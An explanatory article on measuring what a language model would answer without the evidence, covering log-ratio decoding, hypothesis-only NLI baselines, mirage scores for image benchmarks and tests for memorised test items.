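# Discounting what a model would say without the evidence: decoding, rewards, faithfulness tests and contamination checks

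## What is being subtracted, and from what?

A language model is a program that takes in text, and sometimes images, and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To find out what an answer depends on, researchers often run the model twice, once with some part of the input and once without it, and count only the difference between the results. They use this comparison to test benchmarks, catch memorised test questions, steer a model's choice of words, set rewards in training and check whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. The arithmetic is nearly the same in each use, but it is hard to say what the second run measures.

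MADQA is a benchmark of questions about a collection of 800 PDF files, and one of its questions asks when a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened. The answer is 1934. OpenAI's GPT-5 got it right with none of the files in its input. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), the MADQA team put the test questions to six leading models in this way, although the people who wrote the questions had instructions to make them unanswerable without the documents. GPT-5 got 15.2% right and the six models averaged 11.2%. The team puts about 3 points of that average down to luck on yes/no and either/or questions, and the other 8 down to contamination, meaning the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. (One could also call it general knowledge. The restaurant did open in 1934.)

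When a model scores above 80% with the files, the team subtracts what it could have scored without them and counts the remaining 70-odd points as comprehension. This simplest form of the subtraction works tolerably for a total score. It leaves more doubt about a single question, because a model that answers "1934" with the right page in front of it may have used the page or ignored it. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy with the document cannot settle which. A second run without the document offers only a clue. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the same comparison for images as a proxy, since an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image.

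### Priors and evidence

The evidence is the part of the input that an output is supposed to depend on. In a reading test it is the document, and in a question about a picture it is the picture. A reward model (a model that scores replies, usually so that another model can train on the scores) should judge a reply as a response to the user's prompt, so the prompt is the evidence. The evidence can also be the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, or the model's activations (the numbers inside the network while it runs) when a second model is used to describe them. The no-evidence baseline is the score or output when the evidence is missing and the rest of the input is unchanged.

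To turn next-word probabilities into the probability of a long answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens (the words and fragments the model works in), each given the tokens before it. For a short list of options, *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that needs less computation. The method adds up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin each option, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If "Yes" has probability 0.30, "yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.04, with the remainder spread over irrelevant words, the answer "yes" gets a probability of 0.36/0.40, or 0.90.

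The prior is the set of answer probabilities the model gives before it has the evidence. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's output without the document as a stand-in for its prior knowledge, and most of this field does something similar. Besides knowledge, the prior includes outdated facts, a preference for common phrases and any habit of picking the first option on a list.

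### Three ways to take the difference

The crudest measure is the difference in accuracy, which is the share of items a model gets right with the evidence minus the share it gets right without it. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested models on Mexican financial regulation. Claude Sonnet 5 got all 98 questions right when given passages that contained the answers and 22 right without them, a difference of 78 percentage points. This measure needs only graded answers, so it works even for a model whose owner keeps the probabilities private. But it depends on the format of the test, because random guessing gets 50% of items right with two options and 20% with five. For this reason, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced every item from ten visual benchmarks to two options before pooling the scores. The measure also misses changes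 in probability that don't change whether the answer is right. An answer that was right in both runs adds nothing to the difference, even if its probability rose from 0.40 to 0.99.

If the probabilities are available, one can instead subtract them directly for each answer. This works well for a short list of options, where the differences show how much probability moved and to which options (over a complete list, the gains and losses cancel). It is useless for a long passage, because the passage's probability is tiny both with and without the evidence.

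For long text people use the log ratio:

log ratio = log P(answer | question, evidence) − log P(answer | question)

The vertical bar means "given". The log ratio is positive if the evidence made the answer more probable, negative if the evidence made it less probable, and zero if it made no difference. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log ratio of a sentence is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. The individual terms show which words the evidence supported.

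Philosophers of science have repeatedly distinguished a high probability from a raised one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a positive test for a rare disease can leave the disease improbable and still be evidence for it, because the probability rose. The probability with the evidence can be compared to the probability without it by difference or by ratio, and the two measures always agree on whether the evidence counts for or against an answer. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) therefore accepts both as valid, with a cut-off of 0 for the difference and 1 for the ratio (0 for its log).

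The log ratio and the difference in probability can disagree about how much the evidence supports an answer. An answer that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 has a log ratio of 0.69 in natural logarithms, and one that goes from 0.50 to 0.99 has 0.68, but the probability rises by 0.01 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. Rewarding a model by log ratio therefore gives almost the same reward for both changes. According to the encyclopedia, there is a near-consensus among philosophers that the ratio fails as a general measure of support. Engineers use the log ratio anyway, both because it is additive and for the reason that follows.

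### What the ratio measures

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a model gives them these probabilities in its two runs:

| Answer | Without evidence | With evidence | Difference | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 2.00 | +0.69 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The plain probability with the evidence picks A. The log ratio picks B.

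Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, explains what the second choice amounts to. Write y for an answer, e for the evidence and q for the question:

P(y | e, q) = P(e | y, q) × P(y | q) / P(e | q)

Dividing both sides by the prior P(y | q) leaves

P(y | e, q) / P(y | q) = P(e | y, q) / P(e | q)

The left side is the ratio from the table. On the right side, the denominator is the same for every answer, so the ratio is proportional to P(e | y, q), which is how likely the evidence would be if y were the true answer. Ranking answers by log ratio therefore ranks them by how well each one predicts the evidence, regardless of how plausible the answer was beforehand. The log ratio is also called pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language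 Models* (2026) derives the log ratio from the definition of pointwise mutual information, log [P(y, e | q) / (P(y | q) × P(e | q))], by rewriting the joint probability as P(y | e, q) × P(e | q) and cancelling P(e | q).

Suppose evidence of this kind turns up 25% of the time when A is true, 70% when B is true and 35% when C is true. Weighting these rates by the priors and adding them gives 0.175 + 0.140 + 0.035 = 0.35, the overall chance of seeing the evidence. Dividing each term by 0.35 gives the "with evidence" column: 0.50, 0.40, 0.10. The evidence is 2.8 times as likely under B as under A, but A started out 3.5 times as probable as B, so A remains more probable.

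If all three answers instead have a prior of one third and the evidence stays the same, B gets a probability of 0.54, C 0.27 and A 0.19. Using the log ratio amounts to assuming these equal priors, so the result reflects what someone with no prior opinion would conclude from the evidence.

Whether the prior should be subtracted depends on whether the 0.70 reflects knowledge or bias. If A really is the answer to about 70% of questions like this one, it is still the most likely answer after the evidence, ahead of B by five to four, and subtracting the prior discards accurate information. If the 0.70 came from A being the first option on the page, B is the better answer and the subtraction corrects the bias. Shi and colleagues, whose context-aware decoding uses this ratio to choose each word, describe a case where the prior was out of date and deserved a discount. The language model LLaMA was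 given a document saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a model that correctly answers several questions about a passage on Super Bowl 50 without seeing the passage, because the event is famous, though it also adds some wrong details. A log ratio would penalize those correct answers because the model already considered them likely without the passage. The two columns of probabilities can't distinguish these cases, so some outside check on how often the prior is right is needed.

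A second problem is that Bayes' rule applies within one coherent set of probabilities, and the probabilities from separate runs of a model may not form such a set. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring each term separately. For example, it measured the probability a model gave to "Jane Austen" against "William Shakespeare" as a favourite author, how far that shifted after a remark about preferring social observers, and the probability the model gave to the remark after each name. If the model followed Bayes' rule, the shift in log odds would equal the log of the likelihood ratio, and a plot of one against the other would have a slope of 1. In the ten models tabulated, the slope ranged from about 0.30 to 0.48. The models moved in the right direction on average, but much too little, and even the best of them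 moved the wrong way about a quarter of the time. The models were trained only on text prediction and had no more than roughly 15 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better.

A related problem is that newer models can give probabilities that contradict each other. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of connected events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site, and checked whether the answers obeyed the basic rules of probability. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every pairing of model and rule. When all the questions were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. A two-run comparison has to use separate conversations, because the model must not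 see the evidence in the baseline run. It therefore seems safest to treat a log ratio as a well-motivated score and not to read much into small differences between two of them.

### Ways to withhold the evidence

All of this takes the second run for granted, and there are several ways to do it:

- Delete the evidence and leave the question as it stands, with or without a note admitting that something is missing.
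- Put a blank in its place, such as an empty image.
- Swap in the evidence that belongs to another item.
- Train a separate model that never had the evidence. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with a text-only model and a set of chest X-ray questions stripped of their X-rays.
- Average the model's answers over many other items and use the average as the prior, as Sorensen and colleagues do.

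These baselines measure different things. The separate model shows what someone could learn to extract from the questions, which may be far more than the model under test uses. The average captures habits that run across a whole dataset, such as calling most film reviews positive, and has the advantage of giving the model only normal inputs. The gain over that baseline, averaged over all items, is the mutual information between input and answer. Sorensen and colleagues used it to choose prompt wordings without an answer key, and on the largest GPT-3 model this closed 90% of the gap between the average wording's accuracy and the best wording's. A swapped image adds information of its own, since another person's chest X-ray still shows that the question concerns a chest. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training a model to refuse when the image was invalid eliminated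 made-up answers to blank images, and most of the remaining failures involved wrong images from the right field.

Even deletion, seemingly the cleanest method, may not reveal what a model would have believed about the real case, because a question about an absent picture is itself unusual. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from three benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1 both without mentioning the missing image and with a prompt that disclosed it and asked for a best guess. The model scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which spans 30 academic subjects, it did better without the disclosure in 23 subjects and worse in 5. The same model therefore has two different no-evidence baselines on the same questions, and the researchers can only conjecture why.

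The wording of the prompt matters for text too. Hu and colleagues told models to always answer when they had the passages, but allowed them to abstain when the passages were removed. To measure the effect of the wording alone, they tried both prompts on 56 other questions that had no passages. Eight of ten models showed no significant difference, but Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.7 points higher when it had to answer. Correcting for a difference of that size would leave most of its 78-point gap, but would eliminate a gap of ten points.

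The MADQA baseline has the same weakness. Its prompt told the models they were in a guessing experiment and should answer yes/no questions at random. If a model followed that instruction, its answers to those questions would not reflect any prior knowledge, so the 11.2% is probably low.

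## What does a correct answer without the evidence show about a test?

In 2018, researchers found that a simple program could answer much of a natural language inference test correctly without seeing the evidence. In this task, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). The premise is the evidence, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess.

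Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, on the hypotheses and their labels alone. fastText uses only the words and neighbouring word pairs in a sentence. On SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, it got 67.0% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

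The labels leaked because of how people had written the sentences. SNLI's crowd workers saw a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For the true sentence they often made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". For the sentence that might be true they added a motive, or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For the false one they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photo were sleeping. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length is a clue too, as half of the sentences with 12 or more tokens are neutral. The instructions may have contributed, since their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are both strong signs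 of entailment.

Some of these clues predict the label almost perfectly. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) counted how often each pattern in SNLI's training data appears with each label. Of the hypotheses containing "Nobody", 99.7% are contradictions. "Tall human" is just as reliable a sign of a neutral pair, and 96.4% of the hypotheses containing "in this picture" are entailments.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and their hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on six. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result from models that read both sentences (80.6%). They also point out that a model can answer correctly without the premise for two very different reasons. One of their datasets takes its hypotheses from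 school science, for example "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". A model that calls this true without a premise may know some biology, which is arguably part of understanding language. If it calls a sentence false because the sentence mentions a cat, it has learned a quirk of the dataset, but both kinds of correct answer count equally towards accuracy.

Language models now write a lot of test and training data, and they have the same habits. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions, using its original instructions. A hypothesis-only classifier then got 96% of GPT-4's labels right, 91% of Llama's and 86% of Mistral's, compared with 72% for the human-written sentences. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool"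 in more than 10,000 contradictions. Each item looks fine by itself, and the problem only shows up across thousands of them. When the researchers checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand, they agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for the human pairs.

### The same test with images

A question about a picture can leak its answer in the same way. In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues reported results for four leading models of the time (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks of images or video, three general and three medical or biological. They summarised each pairing of model and benchmark with a mirage score:

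mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. In all 24 pairings, according to the paper, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that the images added, which means every mirage score was above 50%.

The paper also gives raw counts for three benchmarks from a later step, in which the team removed leaky questions. Not all of these counts fit that claim. The table shows the scores calculated from them for two of the models. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects, MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA-MM covers expert medicine.

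| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Points added by images | Points above chance without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76% | 48% | 63% | 28 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 62% | 44% | 71% | 18 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 66% | 44% | 67% | 22 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81% | 45% | 55% | 36 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 69% | 32% | 47% | 37 | 12 |
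| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 78% | 38% | 49% | 40 | 18 |

Gemini 3 Pro falls just short of 50% on two of the three. Perhaps the two sets of figures come from different runs.

The larger problem is that the mirage score doesn't subtract chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions about medical scans. Random guessing gets half of those right, so a model that scored 75% with the scans and guessed without them would have a mirage score of 67%. The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required the model to select exactly one answer, which pushed it to guess when it might have declined. The last column of the table subtracts the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on MMMU-Pro, with four options, and 20% on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, with five. After that subtraction, GPT-5.1's score without images is still larger than its gain from images on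 MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, though not on MMMU-Pro. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain from images is larger on all three. Chance therefore explains a good part of the headline result, but much of the result remains after subtracting it.

Some of the remainder must come from regularities in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with only 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions. On a held-out test, it beat the leading models that were given the X-rays, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test items. The trained model could have learned real medical statistics, such as which findings are common, or the writing habits of whoever produced the wrong options. We can't tell which from a high score, just as we couldn't with the chromosomes and the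 cats.

A ratio can also hide how much the images contribute to the ranking of models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) gave 28 models 1,116 science questions with and without the accompanying images. They produced 11,102 correct answers with images and 6,570 without, which would be a mirage score of 59%. But the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 38.6 points to 18.5 when the images were gone. About half the spread that people would read off the leaderboard therefore depended on the images. (In only 9.2% of cases did a model mention that a necessary image was missing.)

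Other visual benchmarks have far fewer questions that models can answer without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 points on the plainest version of the questions. It found no sizable group of questions that models could answer from text alone.

Asadi and colleagues remove every question that any of the models under comparison answered correctly without the image. With three models, this eliminated 74 to 77% of the questions on each of the three benchmarks in the table and changed the ranking of the models on two. Many of these questions are removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 58% of four-option questions. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA with the images, below the 20% expected from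 guessing, presumably because the wording of many remaining questions points towards a wrong option. *DRScaffold* (2026) uses a milder rule and drops a question only when two models both answer it correctly without the image. Two random guessers would do that on about 6% of four-option questions, so this rule discards far fewer good questions but keeps more that can be answered without the image.

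### Telling luck from knowledge

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a blind test with a very different outcome. The benchmark has 522 questions about photos and video clips, each about something the scene implies without showing directly, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words, and a grading model accepts an answer only if it meets every point on a checklist. People scored 93.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the best of 25 models, and 6.6% without the photos and videos, which would give it a mirage score of 12%.

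Format partly explains the contrast with 70 to 80%, so we can't attribute all of it to better questions. There were no options to choose from, and the blind prompt told the model to admit when it lacked the information and not to guess, whereas Asadi and colleagues had pushed their models to answer.

The study's more useful result comes from giving GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each question. It passed 67 questions at least once but only 4 all three times. If a model knows an answer, or can work it out from the wording, it should be right nearly every time. If it guesses with a 50% chance of being right, it should pass at least once on about seven questions in eight and all three times on about one in eight. With about 77 such questions, it would pass 67 at least once and around 10 all three times. The model's lower count of 4 could be due to a smaller chance of guessing correctly on some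 questions. These results show hardly any sign that it knew anything about the missing pictures.

The individual answers fit this. One question asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat. The model correctly answered that the rower had passed behind it, then changed its answer on the next two attempts. Another question asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The model said a flash flood and cited uprooted trees and exposed roots as the visible evidence. The question's mention of mud and rescue workers had partly revealed the answer, and the model made up the trees and roots.

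A single blind run would have counted about 34 of the 522 questions as answerable without the picture, and a second run would have picked out a partly different 34, which is a good reason not to delete questions after one attempt. Three correct answers in three runs rule out most luck, but they don't show whether the cause was knowledge, habit or a leaked answer key. A model that answers "No" to every yes/no question will get the same questions right every time, regardless of their content, and a model that has memorised the test will also be consistent.

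### Measuring each item

To score single items by probability instead of accuracy, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, proposed a measure in bits. One takes a model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) twice, once on the inputs with their labels, and once with an empty string in place of every input. The second version can learn only how common each label is. For an input x with correct label y, the score is

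PVI(x → y) = log₂ P(y | x) − log₂ P(y | empty input)

where the first probability comes from the first model and the second from the second. PVI stands for pointwise V-information, V being the family of models in use. It is the log ratio of the previous section, with a trained baseline in place of a mere deletion.

Suppose the three inference labels are equally common, so the empty-input model gives each a probability of one third. If the full model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the item scores 1.43 bits. If it gives the correct label 0.10, the item scores −1.74 bits, and the model would have done better using only the base rates. Items with negative scores are worth checking because some are mislabelled. In a test of grammatical judgement, "Cynthia chewed." scored −3.5 bits with the label "ungrammatical", and the researchers thought it might well be grammatical.

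The average over a dataset is the usable information. Encrypting a text removes no information in the mathematical sense, but it makes the text useless to a model that can't decrypt it. Usable information therefore depends on the kind of model as well as on the data.

Applying it to SNLI with the language model BERT shows how much each part of the input contributes. The full pair gave 1.19 bits on average for entailment, 1.06 for neutral and 1.31 for contradiction. The hypothesis alone gave about half as much (0.57, 0.55 and 0.59), and the premise alone gave practically nothing. Shuffling all the words of the pair removed less than a tenth of a bit, which is worrying for a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

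Once the model has the hypothesis, the premise adds between 0.5 and 0.7 bits, which is the difference between the full figures and the hypothesis-only ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses the equivalent quantity for images to explain why models might learn to ignore them. Training tries to reduce a penalty called the loss. In ordinary training, the average loss of the best possible model that ignores the image exceeds that of the best possible model overall by exactly the information the image adds to the question. If the answers can nearly be worked out from the questions alone, this difference is tiny and training does little to discourage a model from ignoring the image. Across the ten fields in that study, from pathology slides to video frames, the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 points.

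### What a high score doesn't prove

A model that could answer without the evidence may still use it. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models, trained on both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on the give-aways, but 72.7% is high for pairs on which the obvious give-aways fail. Liu and colleagues made a harsher test from pairs whose give-away phrases all point to the wrong label, and RoBERTa, a stronger model, still got 75.8% of them right. It must have made considerable use of the premise, though its 98.9% on the pairs with helpful phrases suggests that it used those phrases too.

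Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models rely on such shortcuts. They chose items that a simple model had solved, usually from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed and the original clues pointed to the wrong one. In one item, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. They changed the context so that she rides the ox in the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer and failed. RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right. It did worst, at 42%, on neutral pairs that had become entailments, so the old clues still had some influence. Srikanth and Rudinger call high partial-input scores "agnostic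 warning signs", which seems about right, since such a score shows that a shortcut exists, but one has to examine the full model to learn whether it uses it.

In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) test whether a model uses the premise by replacing it with one from another item. If the model first answered "entailment" or "contradiction", its answer should now change, because a random premise almost never bears on the hypothesis. They reject two of the baselines described earlier because a separately trained model is not the model being tested, and deleting part of the input makes the input unusual. They ran versions of their test on ten datasets and found that reliance on shortcuts varied mostly with the dataset, a less optimistic conclusion than Srikanth and Rudinger's. GPT-3 changed its answer less often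 when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its accuracy went up.

The mirage results need the same caution. Asadi and colleagues ran the same models with and without images, so the objection about different models doesn't apply. But GPT-5.1 might still use the image when there is one, even if it answers the same question from its wording when there isn't. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

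### What a low score doesn't prove

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a dataset has no shortcuts because a partial-input model fails on it. To show why, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with one code word added to each premise and another to each hypothesis. If the premise had A, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. With a different code word in the premise, the same three words stood for different labels. Each code word on its own appears equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one sentence learns nothing from it. A model that sees both sentences can score 100% using only the code words.

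Milder versions of such a test occur by accident. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one item, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". That word wouldn't help a person choose the answer, but children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data, and the model correctly chose contradiction.

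Filtering a dataset with partial-input models while building it doesn't solve the problem either. SWAG, a test of choosing how a scene continues, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a stronger model that saw the whole input, soon solved it easily. Feng and colleagues suspect that such filtering can make a dataset just hard enough to fool the models that filter it.

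The result of a blind test also depends on which model takes it and whether that model was trained on similar questions. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long first-person recordings, appears to pass, since a text-only model scored 23.8% on 1,017 four-option questions, where chance is 25%. But that model, Qwen3-8B, is fairly small and had no training on questions of this kind. The chest X-ray guesser was even smaller, but it beat the radiologists after training on 100,000 questions.

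## How is memorised test material told apart from knowledge?

A model that answers correctly with key information missing may be contaminated, but it may also have worked the answer out from the remaining information or known the fact independently of the test.

The direct check is to search the training data, but most developers keep it private. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) search the web instead. They found 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, online alongside their answers. Their automated search agreed with human searchers on 71% of items and erred mostly by missing copies. But an online copy shows only that a model could have seen the question. To find out whether the model remembers it, researchers ask for details that knowledge of the subject shouldn't supply, and compare the success rate with the rate a model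 could achieve without having seen the test.

Inference is hard to rule out completely. Balepur and colleagues also show models only the answer options and ask for an answer and a guess at the question. In one example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might notice that the other three don't degrade and guess that the question is about recycling. When the guessed question matches the real one, they don't count the answer as a shortcut. But a model that had memorised the item could also produce the question, so a match doesn't show whether the model inferred the question or remembered it.

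### Restoring a hidden option

In one common test, the model sees a multiple-choice question with one wrong option hidden and the correct answer marked, and has to supply the hidden text. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried this on six models with 513 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. On average, the models restored 14.2% of the options word for word and got at least half the words right in 45.8%. In a companion test, which hid one long word of the question instead, the models restored the word 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar treat success on either test as a sign of memorisation, counting an option as restored if at least half its words are right, and flag 72.5% of the questions.

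I don't think the 72.5% is strong evidence of memorisation, because the baseline is random guessing, which is about 5% for half an option and almost zero for a word. A competent reader could beat that without having memorised the test. If the visible options are "north", "south" and "east", the reader can infer the fourth, and filling a gap in a sentence closely resembles the task on which developers train language models. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, restored half the words in 76.6% of the options but never a complete option or a single blanked-out word. Reddy and Karmakar call this "distributed memorization". A simpler explanation is that the model wrote long answers, which would often contain half the right words but never match exactly.

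A better baseline is a reference model that cannot have seen the test. Suppose a model restores 60 of 100 hidden options. Assume that it always restores the ones it has memorised, and restores the others as often as the reference model does. If m is the memorised share and r is the reference model's success rate, then

0.60 = m + (1 − m) × r, so m = (0.60 − r) / (1 − r)

| | Reference restores 5% | Reference restores 50% |
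|---|---|---|
| Excess over the reference | 55 points | 10 points |
| Estimated share memorised | 58% | 20% |
| Chance that a restored option came from memory | 96% | 33% |

Nearly every success probably comes from memory if the 5% reference is used, but with the 50% reference two in three are ordinary guesses, and there may be no contamination at all. With 100 questions, the sampling error on the difference is about 7 points, so a gap of 10 could be luck. It could also mean that the model under test is slightly better at guessing what an exam writer would put. This second explanation is hard to rule out because the models least likely to have seen a test are those released before it, and they are usually weaker.

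Another approach is to test the same model on different questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports hidden-option tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance. All three models restored far fewer options on the new questions than on three existing benchmarks. This comparison holds the model's ability constant, but the models may have restored fewer options because the new wrong options are harder to guess.

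Contaminated models can fail the test as well. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained the small model LLaMA3-8B on MMLU's test questions until it scored 98%. It then restored 4.8% of hidden options, while the original model restored 8.2%. Evidently a model can learn which answer to choose without being able to recite the others on request. (The heavy training may also have made it worse at following instructions.)

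### Naming the dataset

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, get their baseline from the same model by changing the prompt. They give the model the beginning of a test item and ask it to finish the text. One prompt names the dataset and the part of it that the item comes from, and asks for an exact match. The other asks only for a sensible completion. They score each completion by its overlap with the real text and average over ten items. If naming the dataset and the part raises the overlap by a statistically significant amount, they call that part contaminated. For GPT-4, one overlap measure rose from 0.36 to 0.63 on WNLI, a small set of inference problems, but stayed at 0.16 on the test reviews of IMDB, a film dataset.

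The worked example comes from WNLI. GPT-4 was given a text about a dog chasing a cat up a tree, ending "It waited at the top", along with the label "entailment", and had to supply the second sentence of the pair. When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which matches the dataset's sentence exactly. Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence with the same meaning.

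Such an improvement could occur without contamination, because the dataset's name can indicate what kind of sentence to write. WNLI's builders made the second sentences by replacing a pronoun with a noun, so a model that has learned this method could write the correct sentence without having seen the item. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain the improvement, since the prompts differ only in the name. The improvement does show that the model has learned something about WNLI, but possibly from a paper describing the dataset.

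Their more successful method drops the baseline. GPT-4 compares the completions with the originals, and the method reports contamination if ten completions include at least one exact match or two near matches. Its results agreed with human judges on all 14 dataset parts for GPT-4 and 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. The prompt comparison, using the same overlap measure as above, agreed on 13 for GPT-4 and 7 for GPT-3.5. But the judges applied the same rule to the same kind of completions, so their agreement with the method mostly shows that GPT-4 can replace a human reader. In a more independent check, GPT-3.5 was deliberately trained on parts of three datasets, and the method then found an exact match from each. This is good evidence that the method can detect contamination, but it doesn't measure false alarms.

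### Subtracting a reference model's probability

If the probabilities are available, nobody has to ask the model to recite anything. A memorised text should have an unusually high probability. So should a proverb or a copyright notice, and for that reason some detectors subtract the log probability from a reference model:

calibrated score = log P(text) under the target model − log P(text) under the reference model

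Suppose a proverb has a log probability of −10 under the target model and −11 under the reference model, while an obscure exam question has −60 and −85. The proverb looks more familiar if we consider only the target model. Subtracting the reference log probability from the target log probability gives the proverb a score of 1 and the exam question a score of 25. This is the same log ratio as before, except that it compares two models rather than two inputs.

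The subtraction seems to help when the reference is good. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a random half of the questions from each of six benchmarks to a model's training data, then tested whether detectors could tell the halves apart. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random seen question above a random unseen one, which would be 50% for guessing. In their first tests, a detector with a reference model averaged 89%, and three that used only the target model averaged about 73%. But the reference method assumes access to data like the target's training data, which outsiders seldom have.

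The random split matters a great deal. Researchers who can't control a model's training often treat old texts as "seen" and new texts as "unseen", but old and new texts differ in more than exposure. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight collections used to evaluate detectors of seen texts, a task usually called membership inference. They tried to separate the seen texts from the unseen ones without consulting any language model under test, much as a hypothesis-only baseline ignores the premise, and beat the best published detector on all eight collections.

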